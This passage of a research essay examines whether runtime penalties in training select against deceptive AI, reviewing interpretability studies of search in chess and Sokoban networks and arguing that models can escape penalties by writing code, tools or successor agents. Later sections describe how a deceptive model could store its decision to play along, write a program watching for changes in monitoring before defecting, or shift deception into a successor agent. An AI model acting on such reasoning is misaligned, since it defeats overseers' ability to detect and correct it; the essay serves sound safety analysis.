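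Researchers have since observed small transformers, the type of network most language models use, storing their training tasks in some cases and learning a general method in others. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), a transformer was given examples of a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. When training included up to about 64 rules, the network did as well as possible on those rules but couldn't handle new ones. Above roughly 2,900, it could handle new rules and learned much as it would have from an unlimited supply.

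Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same switch in three settings and explained it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. On their account, a solution that stores every task becomes more complex as the tasks multiply, until a general solution is preferable even though it is less accurate on the training tasks. A formula with three fitted parameters predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. Their explanation is close to Hubinger's point about tables. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) offer another in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They found that the parts of a network that memorize and the parts that generalize are largely independent, so the switch depends on how quickly training develops each. Training might then fail to produce a table because a table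 takes too long to learn, even if the network has room for it.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of random processes and found two thresholds in that number. Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes the processes. Between the two, it learns a general method first but switches to memorizing if training continues. Above the upper threshold, the network apparently can't encode the processes reliably, so it keeps using the general method.

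These experiments support Hubinger's claim that networks eventually stop relying on storage as the number of tasks grows, although none of them penalized computation. They give less support to the claim that search replaces it. The general method in Gibson and colleagues' networks looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts from how often each continuation occurred. This looks more like the direct heuristics Shah expected than like search, because it doesn't generate and test policies. The experiments don't settle whether larger networks search.

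Direct heuristics can also fail outside training. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a model that learns to predict spheres bouncing in a box. If the spheres mostly hit their close neighbors during training, a speed penalty favors checking only for those collisions, and the predictions fail once the spheres mix. Hubinger suggests that more varied training data might fix this. But more variety would also give the model more to store, which could make an inner search more likely.

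### Does a preference for simplicity carry over any better?

If penalizing time can produce a search that favors simplicity, developers might prefer to select for simplicity directly, but they may still not know what they are getting. Hubinger points out that the simplest search algorithm needn't use the same standard of simplicity that training used to select it. For example, a search that runs its candidates side by side gives weight to speed even if training gave none.

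This reply makes speed penalties look no worse than the alternative, but it doesn't restore the argument that they prevent deception. That argument requires the penalty to affect which policy the search picks. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports a stronger version of Hubinger's objection, in which speed priors "collapse into simplicity priors" when models are large enough and tasks varied enough. "Collapse" is too strong for searches that test candidates by running them, since a pool of slow candidates still makes the whole search slow, and the chosen policy can account for most of the total runtime if it runs often enough.

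In a 2019 post, Hubinger concluded only that a time penalty can't be the whole solution. In 2022 Hubinger still expected that a stronger bias towards speed would make models safer on balance, but has since come to think that selecting for small circuits does not get rid of deceptive models.

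## How much search fits inside one forward pass

The arguments so far assume that a trained network searches, and the worked examples allowed that search many steps, such as 1,000 candidates at 100 steps each. A single forward pass allows far fewer, at least when the steps must happen in order. Researchers have looked for signs of search inside several trained networks, and most of what they found is search over actions, such as chess moves. The chosen action is already the answer, while a search over algorithms produces an algorithm that the model still has to run.

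### A fixed budget of layers

A forward pass takes about the same amount of compute whatever the network is calculating, so training can't reward a network for finishing early. All of the network's computations have to share a fixed number of layers. In a transformer, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. A longer input takes more arithmetic because it has more positions, but it goes through the same number of layers.

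A step that needs the result of an earlier step must run in a later layer, while independent steps can share a layer if it is wide enough. Suppose a 50-layer network tests methods that each take ten layers to run and two to score. It can test four of them in sequence, or as many in parallel as its width allows, with all of the parallel tests finishing by layer 12. If the tests use the real input, the network already has the winning method's answer and doesn't need to run that method again. A method that needs 60 layers won't fit however the tests are arranged.

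So the budget sets a hard limit on how long a candidate can run, but puts little pressure on candidates below the limit.

### Designs that charge for each extra step

With early exit, training can penalize each extra layer the model uses. With pondering, in which the network runs again on its own output, training can penalize each extra pass. With a looped network, which applies the same few layers repeatedly, it can penalize each extra loop.

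Pondering adds computation one full pass at a time, so if a task needs 60 layers and the network has 50, the network has to run twice, which provides 100 layers and leaves 40 to spare. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* warns that after a jump like this, training may find a program that misbehaves before it finds one that only does the task. Smaller networks make the jumps smaller, but a network that is too small may fail at the task however many times it runs. Early exit avoids the problem by changing the depth one layer at a time.

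If developers raise the number of runs for all tasks together, they limit only the maximum. To come closer to penalizing the average, they can train a second model to predict the minimum number of runs each task needs. The post recommends training this model offline, because a deceptive network might otherwise manipulate it into granting more runs than the task needs.

A penalty per layer, pass or loop counts only sequential steps. A wide network could carry out deceptive reasoning in the same layers as the task and finish just as early. No one can yet reliably measure how much computation a network actually uses, but the post suggests that better interpretability tools might eventually do so, which would let training penalize that computation directly.

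### Ten steps out of ten thousand

Carlsmith estimates that the decision to play along with training takes around 0.1 percent of a model's computation. The estimate assumes a network with 1,000 layers and about ten sequential steps per layer, so ten steps of reasoning take up one layer in a thousand. At the same number of steps per layer, they would take up 1 percent of a 100-layer network and nearly 7 percent of a 15-layer one. The pressure against this reasoning therefore gets weaker as networks get deeper, unless the reasoning also gets longer.

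Carlsmith's figure is a thousand times the share of parameters that a deceptive model might save by having a simpler goal, but nobody knows how training trades computation off against parameters.

The 0.1 percent estimate assumes that the model does nothing useful for the task until it has finished reasoning about training. If it can do that reasoning while other parts of the network are still working out what the question means, there may be no delay, and the reasoning only takes up some of the network's width. The estimate also fits recurrent networks poorly. Storing the conclusion "do well in training" further reduces the computation that deception requires. But once the stored conclusion produces good behavior by itself, gradient descent might keep it and remove the goal that led to it, which would be a more hopeful outcome.

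### The dispute over whether training favors search

With so few sequential steps available, a network might do better without any search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues this on the grounds that heuristics make better use of a fixed amount of computation. It compares two game-playing systems. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, examines tens of thousands of positions before a move when it runs with its external search program, while AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, very likely does no such search. The author was less sure about AlphaZero's network on its own, which probably didn't search but had learned in training to imitate the results of a search.

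Besides his point about general-purpose heuristics, John Wentworth replied that search is recursive. Solving a problem usually means solving smaller problems, and one search procedure can handle all of them. An ordinary computer program can call the same procedure repeatedly, but a standard transformer has separate parameters for each layer. To use the same procedure in layer 5 and layer 12, it has to learn the procedure twice. Wentworth's argument is stronger for looped networks, which can reuse what they have learned.

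### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar in design to AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its move-choosing network without the external search. The network has 15 layers, picks a move in one forward pass, and reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, reasoning that simple heuristics probably wouldn't solve them.

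For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position and ran the network on both. They then copied the network's intermediate values, called activations, from the altered run into the original one, a single square at a time. In layer 10, overwriting the activations at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, typically reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50 percent probability into 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive of the other squares would have lowered it only to about 37 percent.

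One attention component in layer 12 often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this link means setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles that was enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, identified the later move with 92 percent accuracy. When Jenner and colleagues tried the same probe on an untrained network, it identified the landing square with 15 percent accuracy.

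This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. It isn't yet evidence of search, since Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 positions with two about equally good first moves. Disturbing a square that mattered later in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance. The results look like a comparison of lines, but Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

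So this kind of network can do slightly more search than the objection implied. Nothing in these studies suggests that the network compares thousands of lines, as the external search does. There are also signs of the duplication that separate layers would require. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention components that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers.

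The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's preferred move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions, but the late layers increasingly favored safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. Training affects a search only through the output, so it rewards a faster or better search less where a heuristic overrides that search.

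The same method shows how much the network depends on its full depth. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. Stopping even one layer early therefore lowered the rating substantially, although nobody had trained the network to answer early.

If Leela's network searches at all, it searches over moves. A runtime penalty could affect how much computation it uses to look ahead, but the move it picks is not an algorithm that could be made faster. The network is also an unusually favorable case for finding look-ahead, because it was trained to match the choices of an external search.

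### Planning and pausing in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a looped network that plays it. The network runs three layers three times per move, for a total of nine sequential layers, and keeps its internal state between moves. During training, it loses 0.1 points for every step and gets 10 for finishing the level, with smaller rewards for placing boxes.

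Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict whether a box would leave each square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes that grew over successive steps, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network extended several routes at once and dropped those that turned out to be blocked. Editing the activations that held a plan changed the agent's actions.

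*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant finding for runtime penalties. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step. Its plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step while circling, compared with 1.4 at other times. When the researchers made the agent stand still and think for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They then trained new versions with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. The smaller the waiting penalty, the more waiting replaced circling, while the total time spent on both hardly changed.

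The agent had learned to accept a penalty in exchange for more computation. Six steps lose it 0.6 points and finishing gains it 10, so, ignoring the smaller rewards, a pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. On average, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, with larger gains on harder levels, so it makes sense to pause on some levels and not others. This suggests that a runtime penalty removes extra computation only where the penalty exceeds the reward that the computation adds. That is compatible with the argument that such a penalty selects against deceptive reasoning, which is supposed to add no reward during training, but the agent's pauses don't test that argument.

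In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, because they found no record of how good each plan was. According to the post *Searching for Search*, researchers don't have a clear idea of what search is beyond the familiar examples, which is a reason to be cautious about such conclusions.

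Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the process in the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. They found that 59 channels, each a grid of values covering the board, hold the planned routes. Erasing the values these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 percent. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the other. The researchers consider this the kind of inner optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described, and found similar mechanisms in four other trained networks.

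They also found something close to forwarding. Training subtracts 0.1 points per step, and the network tends to choose the shorter of two routes even though the channels that hold the routes don't record their length. Each loop extends a route by only a few squares, so the shorter one usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the other. A preference that training imposed on the whole agent therefore operates in its search, through a race much like the searches that run candidates side by side. The researchers were able to make the agent take the longer route by exploiting how the race works, so the preference isn't very secure.

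This is also a search over actions. The winning plan is a list of pushes for one level, not a method that the network could apply to another level. Each move on the board loses 0.1 points, but that penalty doesn't apply to computation inside the network.

### Learning a rule within the pass

The clearest example of a search over algorithms comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. In this paper, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each sequence had its own fixed rule for turning one item into the next. They found that the trained networks use a form of gradient descent inside the forward pass to fit a rule to the items seen so far, then apply it to the latest item. The network's parameters don't change, and the fitted rule exists only in its activations.

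Take the sequence 1, 2, 4 and suppose that the next number is always w times the current one. The network has two examples to learn from, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the error to minimize is

½(2 − w)² + ½(4 − 2w)²

Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. At w = 2 the network would predict 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single layer of simplified attention can carry out one such step. More steps need more layers, so depth limits how closely the network can fit the rule. (They also designed a special layer that finds the best fit in one go.)

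In this construction, the layer updates the prediction directly without storing w, so the first step above changes the prediction from 0 to 4. Finding the rule and running it are parts of the same arithmetic. The networks do search for something that they then have to apply, which is the kind of search the dispute over inherited penalties is about. But every rule of this form takes one multiplication to run, so a runtime penalty would not favor one rule over another.

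It is uncertain how widely this happens. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyzes a simplified one-layer transformer and shows that training produces this gradient step if the data meet a certain condition. Otherwise, the trained network generally does something else. Whether the step counts as search again depends on the definition. Wentworth counts gradient descent as search, but *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that a network taking five steps of it wouldn't be very search-like, because most of the work lies in whatever sets the starting point and the error signal. Under either definition, the process produces a rule that the network then has to apply.

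### What language models can do without writing it down

These networks are small and specialized. For large language models, the available measurements cover how many dependent steps they can complete, not whether they search. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models chains of simple steps, each of which retrieves a value and combines it with the result so far. Without written reasoning, even the larger models, including Gemma3 (27 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), failed on chains of more than six steps. Extra parameters evidently don't help much with this kind of task. They can make a network wider without adding sequential steps. With written reasoning, the models could complete much longer chains.

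Models can answer many questions without a long chain of thought. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three models scored between 68 and 95 percent on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, with answers limited to 32 tokens. The paper uses this limit to approximate a single forward pass. The approximation is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because a model that writes 32 tokens makes 32 passes and can use the early tokens to produce later ones.

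*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models' activations during written reasoning to test whether they work out the whole solution in the first pass and then write it up. On mathematical and logical problems in particular, the final answer could be read from the activations only towards the end, which suggests that the models were working it out as they wrote.

The six-step limit comes from testing 2024 and 2025 models on one artificial task, and newer models may manage more. A network trained for a single task can also fit more into a pass, as the nine-layer Sokoban network shows. But if a general model can complete only a handful of dependent steps in a pass, it has little room to test a method by running it. With a limit of six, a four-step method would leave two steps for coming up with it and judging the result. To test a longer method, the model would have to spread the search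 over many tokens, each requiring another forward pass.

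## The case that written-out plans, code and agents escape the penalty

A model that has too little room to run a method can still write the method down and leave the running to something else. It might write a plan, a program, a tool or the setup for another AI agent. Suppose the model takes s steps to find such an output and w steps to write it, and something else later runs the output k times, at r steps per run. If the penalty stops when the model finishes writing, then

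penalized steps = s + w

total steps = s + w + kr

The number of penalized steps doesn't depend on r or k. Two outputs that take equally long to find and write therefore incur the same penalty, even if one runs for a second and the other for a century. If the slower output takes one fewer step to write, its penalty is lower.

Training compares models by their scores, and writing out a slow program doesn't lower a model's score if training ignores how long the output runs. A model can therefore escape the penalty without trying to. The argument doesn't apply in the same way if training sets a time limit for the program or scores its speed.

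### A short program with a long run

Kt, the length of a program in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, helps to show how much the two penalties can differ. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) illustrates the running-time term with a very short program that runs for a million years before answering. Suppose that program is 200 bits long and its computer performs a billion steps per second. It then runs for about 3 × 10^22 steps, the logarithm of which is about 75, so the answer has a Kt of about 275, provided that no other program prints it with a lower total.

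The program is also a string of bits, so it has its own Kt. Another program could print those 200 bits with a few extra bits of code and a few hundred steps, for a Kt of perhaps 215. That looks fairly close to the answer's Kt because Kt uses the logarithm of the number of steps. Printing the program takes a few hundred steps, while producing the answer takes 3 × 10^22.

This comparison works only if the answer is long. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) points out that a program can produce any string quickly by containing the string and printing it, but the program is then about as long as the string. A short answer therefore always has a low Kt, however hard it was to find. Kt measures what the best program needs to produce an answer, not the work of finding that program. A penalty on a model's own steps includes that work, so the next example counts steps.

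### The shortest tour of 20 cities

Suppose a model must supply a program that finds the shortest round trip through 20 cities. The simplest method is to try every tour. The starting city and direction of travel don't affect the length, so there are 19!/2 tours to try, or about 6 × 10^16. Adding up 20 distances for each tour takes about 1.2 × 10^18 steps.

The Held-Karp method saves most of this work by reusing partial results. It fixes a starting city, then finds the shortest path from there through every set of other cities, for each city in the set where the path could end. It works from the smallest sets up. For example, the shortest path through Leeds, York and Hull that ends in Hull must be the shortest path through Leeds and York, ending in one of those two, plus a last leg to Hull. The method has already found both of the possible earlier paths, so it only adds the last leg to each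 and compares the totals. According to *Message Passing and Combinatorial Optimization* (2015), this reduces the work for N cities from the order of N! to the order of N² × 2^N. For 20 cities, that is about 4 × 10^8 steps.

At a billion steps per second, trying every tour takes almost 40 years and Held-Karp takes less than half a second. But Held-Karp is harder to think of, and the program for it is longer. The first two rows of this table use invented figures for those costs:

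| | Try every tour | Held-Karp |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to find the method | 100 | 400 |
| Steps to write the program | 60 | 150 |
| Steps to run it on 20 cities | 1.2 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^8 |
| Penalized steps if the model also runs it | about 1.2 × 10^18 | about 4 × 10^8 |
| Penalized steps if the model only writes it | 160 | 550 |

If the model runs the program itself, running time makes up almost all of the penalty, and the extra 390 steps for finding and writing Held-Karp are too few to matter. But those steps are the only difference in penalty if the model just writes the program, so the penalty favors the program that takes 40 years. Checking the answers doesn't reveal the problem, because both programs find the shortest tour. A test with eight cities wouldn't reveal it either, since the slow program would have only 2,520 tours to try.

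The penalty favors whichever program is easiest to find and write, and sometimes that is the fast one. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a large set of linear equations, which a model can solve with a single call to a highly optimized library. If a library contains a good route finder, calling it may take fewer tokens than writing a loop over all tours. The penalty is more likely to favor a slow program when the model has to write the method itself. *TSP Escapes the O(2^n n^2) Curse* (2024) describes a method that is slightly faster than Held-Karp on large problems, the first such improvement in sixty years. It recasts the calculation as a kind of matrix multiplication, so a program for it would probably be even longer than one for Held-Karp.

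### Plans, code, tools and successor agents

A person may carry out a plan that a model writes. If warehouse staff ask how to find a missing part, the model could tell them to open every box, or it could work out which deliveries might have included the part and list only those boxes. The first plan is shorter and takes less thought to write, but it may take the staff several days to carry out. The main pressure against it comes from readers, who can often see that a plan is wasteful before they start and can give it a low score if training uses human ratings. Many AI agents, however, carry out their own plans. If an agent does this within the same episode, those steps count toward the penalty, so the plan doesn't escape it.

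Code that a model writes runs later, perhaps within seconds or perhaps every night for years, and whoever owns the computer pays for it. Developers can test code automatically, so training can strongly reward correctness. But a reward for correctness alone can't distinguish a fast correct program from a slow one, as Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *RLPF*. In the benchmarks that *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews, model-written code is generally slower than expert human code. We would expect this if the escape argument were right, but it isn't evidence that a runtime penalty is responsible, because training with no penalty on the model's computation would also fail to reward fast programs.

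When a model runs a solution itself, each further run adds to the pressure for that solution to be fast. A reusable tool widens the gap between the computation the model is penalized for and the computation done elsewhere, because each further run by others uses their resources and leaves the model's penalty unchanged.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. For each type of problem, GPT-4 wrote a Python function based on three examples and tested it on three more. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, then used the function on new problems, so GPT-4 had to do its part only once. One type of problem was to work out the order of five objects from a list of conditions. GPT-4's function checked every possible order against the conditions, which is sensible for five objects because they have only 120 possible orders, but fifteen objects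 have 1.3 trillion. Anyone who later used the tool on more objects would have to wait for the brute-force search, long after GPT-4 had finished its part. Cai and colleagues didn't penalize GPT-4's computation, so the example shows only how easily a slow search can end up in a tool.

A successor agent is an AI system that a model builds, trains or configures and that then acts on its own. It may run for months, search for methods itself and write further programs, so a short piece of writing can lead to computation with no obvious limit. Models can already do a modest version of this. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents ten hours and access to a graphics processor to improve small language models through further training. The ten-hour limit covers the agent's work on the small model, but not the computation that the improved model would use once in service.

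Pressure for correctness is weakest for successor agents, because tests can cover only a small part of what an agent will do over months of work. Pressure on length is also weak, because a model that can write a short training script doesn't have to write out the successor's billions of parameters.

### Why a stricter penalty can push work outward

A short program can start a large amount of computation. In Lin and Xu's example of checking ten million numbers, a loop takes a few dozen tokens to write, while a model that reasons through the checks one by one needs additional tokens for each number. They argue that, for any fixed token budget, some problems are too large for a model to use certain methods without a tool. Their budget includes the prompt, everything the model writes, and the tool's input and output, but not the tool's running time. Lin and Xu wanted to explain why tools make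 models more capable, but the same accounting lets slow programs escape a penalty.

Writing a program has disadvantages as well. The call to the tool may fail, for example. Let d be the reward the model loses on average by relying on an outside program, and let p be the penalty per step. If the method takes r steps to run inside the model and w steps to write out, writing it out gives the better score when

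p(r − w) > d, or equivalently r > w + d/p

If w is 200, d is 0.1 and p is 0.0001, the model does better to write out any method that takes more than 1,200 steps. If developers make the penalty ten times stricter, this threshold falls to 300. Methods that take between 300 and 1,200 steps then move outside the model, where the penalty doesn't affect their speed. A developer who measured only the model's own steps would see fewer of them and might wrongly conclude that the model had found faster methods.

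Sometimes d is negative, because outside programs are more reliable than the model's own reasoning. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six models write programs for 40 kinds of algorithmic problems, including sorting and finding paths through graphs. The models answered 17.37 percent correctly when they worked through their programs in text, and 48.84 percent when Python ran the same programs. Ordinary written reasoning did about as well as simulating the code, at 17.21 percent, so the advantage came from having Python run the program. The group included fairly small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and stronger ones may be better at simulating code. But wherever a gap like this exists, training that rewards correct answers already encourages models to move work to outside programs, and a runtime penalty adds to that incentive.

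The evidence is better for movement in the opposite direction, from tools into the model. *AdaTIR* (2026) describes training that discourages unnecessary tool calls and reduced them by 22.1 to 97.6 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the average fell from 0.83 calls per problem to 0.02, and accuracy rose slightly. The trained model also had an advantage when it couldn't use tools, which suggests that it learned to do more of the work itself. If penalizing tool calls moves work into the model, penalizing the model's own reasoning could plausibly move work out, but this experiment didn't test that.

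*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports a pattern that would fit. Agents that reasoned briefly called tools more often than agents that reasoned at length. However, the first group were mostly weaker models, and their calls failed more often. Differences in ability might explain both the length of reasoning and the frequency of tool use.

The outside system can also be another model. *SplitReason* (2025) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to hand parts of its reasoning to one with 32 billion. Handing over parts at random improved accuracy in some cases, so a small model can benefit before it learns when to hand parts over. The training changed only the small model. A runtime penalty applied only to the small model's steps would encourage more handovers and do nothing to make the larger model's reasoning more efficient.

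### What this means for deception

The speed argument against deception assumes that a deceptive model has to keep doing extra reasoning under the penalty. Memory already weakens this assumption because, as *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out, the model only has to look up a stored conclusion. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* considers memory that lasts from one episode to the next even worse for the argument.

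Suppose a model takes ten steps to work out that it should play along with training, five to record this in a note, and one to read the note. Over 10,000 episodes, a model without memory uses 100,000 steps on this reasoning. A model with a note uses about 10,000, nearly all of them on reading. If an honest model also reads a note at the start of each episode, perhaps one that describes its task, the deceptive model's disadvantage falls to about 15 steps across all the episodes.

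Carlsmith suggests that storing a conclusion in memory may also have a drawback. The conclusion takes up space much as a goal stored in the parameters does, so the deceptive model may lose some of the advantage of having a simpler goal. But he allows that an external memory might be different. That seems likely if the penalty on length applies only to the network, because a text file outside the network adds nothing to its size.

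Some deceptive reasoning is harder to store. A model can't rely on a note to determine whether it is safe to defect, because the answer changes with the circumstances. The model would have to check again each time, and each check would add to the penalty. It might still be able to write a program that checks for some sign, such as a change in who is monitoring the system, and leave it running. The program's checks would not add to the penalty, but it could detect only signs that the model had thought of in advance.

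A successor agent could take over all of this reasoning. In the earlier example of a 30-bit honest policy and a 28-bit deceptive one, the honest policy saved ten steps per run, so enough runs inside the model could in principle make up for the longer search. If the model writes out the policy for something else to run, the penalty doesn't count those steps, so saving them can't make up for the longer search, however many times the policy runs.

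The model that builds such an agent need not be deceptive itself. As in the minimal-circuits argument, it might search for an agent that passes a set of tests and happen to find a deceptive one. All the deceptive reasoning would then happen in the successor, after the penalty had stopped applying. Even a penalty strict enough to remove every step of such reasoning from the original model would not prevent it in the successor.

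### Pressures that remain on the output

The model still has to devise its output under the penalty. To write an agent that deceives people successfully, a model would have to work out what the agent's overseers will check and how the agent should respond, which takes steps. A limit on the model's steps also limits how much it can write. Devising a good program can be difficult even when running it takes none of the model's steps. In the experiments by Tong and colleagues, more than half of the answers were wrong even when Python ran the programs.

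A limit on length does little to limit running time, though, as the million-year program shows. The model can also leave part of the search for a solution until after the penalty has stopped. For example, it could write out Levin's search, a short program that tries every program with steadily increasing time limits. Pure Levin search would be far too slow for most purposes, but the model could instead write out any search that is easy to describe and practical to run.

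People can also read what the model writes and may catch problems before anything runs. They can't reliably read the computation inside a forward pass. A programmer would quickly notice a loop over every possible tour, and might notice a hidden instruction in a plan. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in readable text instead of internally, as one way to put more pressure on deceptive reasoning. A runtime penalty that moves work into readable text could therefore make a model easier to oversee, even if the methods it writes out are slow.

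How much this helps depends on the output. A one-page plan is easy to read, while ten thousand lines of code take days to review properly. People may be able to read the script that trained a successor agent and still not know what the agent learned, because that depends on parameters they can't interpret. Someone also has to read the output before it runs, which is less likely when a model writes and runs hundreds of programs a day.

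Finally, an inner optimizer may prefer fast outputs because speed serves its aims. If its criterion depends on the customer getting a route today, it will choose Held-Karp over the 40-year program and accept the extra 390 steps. Most aims are easier to achieve with fast tools, so this could be a common reason for models to write efficient code. But this preference extends only to cases where speed serves the model's aims. A preference for speed that training has produced inside the model might not carry over to what it writes. In the Sokoban network, for example, the shorter route usually won because it was the first to connect a box to its target. If a model writes two programs without running either, neither finishes first, so the faster one has no such advantage.

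A deceptive model would also have reason to make its successor efficient. The successor would then pursue the deceptive model's aims with little wasted computation, but it would have no reason to drop any deceptive reasoning that served those aims.

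## When training also charges for running the output

An output escapes a runtime penalty only if it runs after the penalty is calculated, or if the penalty doesn't count its running time. Many outputs run earlier than is assumed in the argument that they escape. When a coding model submits a program during training, the training system normally runs it on tests before computing the score, so it could time those runs and penalize the model for how long they take.

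Runtime can be counted up to the end of a forward pass, the end of an episode, or some point in deployment. A forward pass ends when the network produces a token, and the number of layers limits it. An episode ends when training computes the score, and it may contain thousands of passes as well as tool calls and test runs. Deployment comes afterwards, when people use the model and the things it has made. Training can penalize anything in the episode, but it can penalize what happens in deployment only if developers record it and train on it later.

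Take the earlier formula, with s steps to find an output, w to write it and r for each run, and suppose the output runs k times before training computes the score and K times afterwards. If training charges for those runs at the same rate as for the model's own steps, then

penalized steps = s + w + kr

total steps = s + w + kr + Kr

Outputs differ both in how much they run before the score and in whether those runs count:

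| Output | Does it run before training computes the score? | Does its running time affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Yes, with a forward pass for each token | Only if training limits or penalizes length |
| Tool call | Yes | Through any time limit; a charge per call ignores running time |
| Submitted code | Yes, on the tests | Only with a time limit or a speed reward, and only on the test inputs |
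| Saved tool | On the tests, if there are any; most runs come later | As for submitted code during tests; not for later runs |
| Successor agent | Usually only in a short evaluation | Rarely, and not for later work |

Penalizing the output's runtime does little to encourage efficient algorithms if the test inputs are too small. Suppose training runs the model's route program once and penalizes every step. On seven cities, trying every tour takes about 2,500 steps and Held-Karp takes about 6,300, so the brute-force program gets the lower penalty. On 20 cities, brute force takes about three billion times as many steps as Held-Karp.

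### Written reasoning leaves the pass but not the episode

A chain of thought lets a model do more sequential steps of computation than one forward pass allows, because in each pass the model can read what it wrote earlier and continue from there. But all those passes happen before the episode is scored, so a runtime penalty on the episode can still cover them.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much can happen between one piece of readable text and the next. They use circuit depth, counting operations that combine at most two numbers. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits of 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. (These are elementary operations, so the number of useful reasoning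 steps is far smaller.)

The depth depends on the network's design. In a standard transformer, it is roughly proportional to the number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) finds the same with a refined definition. In a recurrent network, which passes hidden values from each token to the next, the depth also grows with the length of the text. It grows much faster if the model feeds its final hidden values back to its first layer in place of words, assuming that people can't read those values. A limit on layers then does little to restrict the depth, though a penalty on every pass would still apply.

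*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit with a task that has to be done in order. The model receives a sequence of rotations from a set of 60 and must name the rotation they add up to, so guessing succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. Without written steps, a small transformer trained on this task could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A four-layer network that wrote down each intermediate result solved sequences of 128 rotations, the longest tested.

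Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. Filler gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no intermediate results for later passes to build on. Writing only every second result, or fewer, also left the networks at chance. So on this task, a length penalty can't shorten the reasoning without losing the correct answer. Removing the written reasoning from larger open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, also lowered their accuracy on two kinds of math test by 52 to 82 percentage points.

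Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training reinforces whatever scored well, doesn't penalize the length of this reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 9,988 tokens per problem and got 42.3 percent right. After training with a length penalty on the whole response, it averaged 5,146 tokens and got 42.6 percent right. Training with an adaptive penalty on individual steps, combined with rewards for good steps, brought this to 4,367 tokens and 46.5 percent. Most of that gain in accuracy came from the rewards, since the same training without a length penalty reached 45.7 percent.

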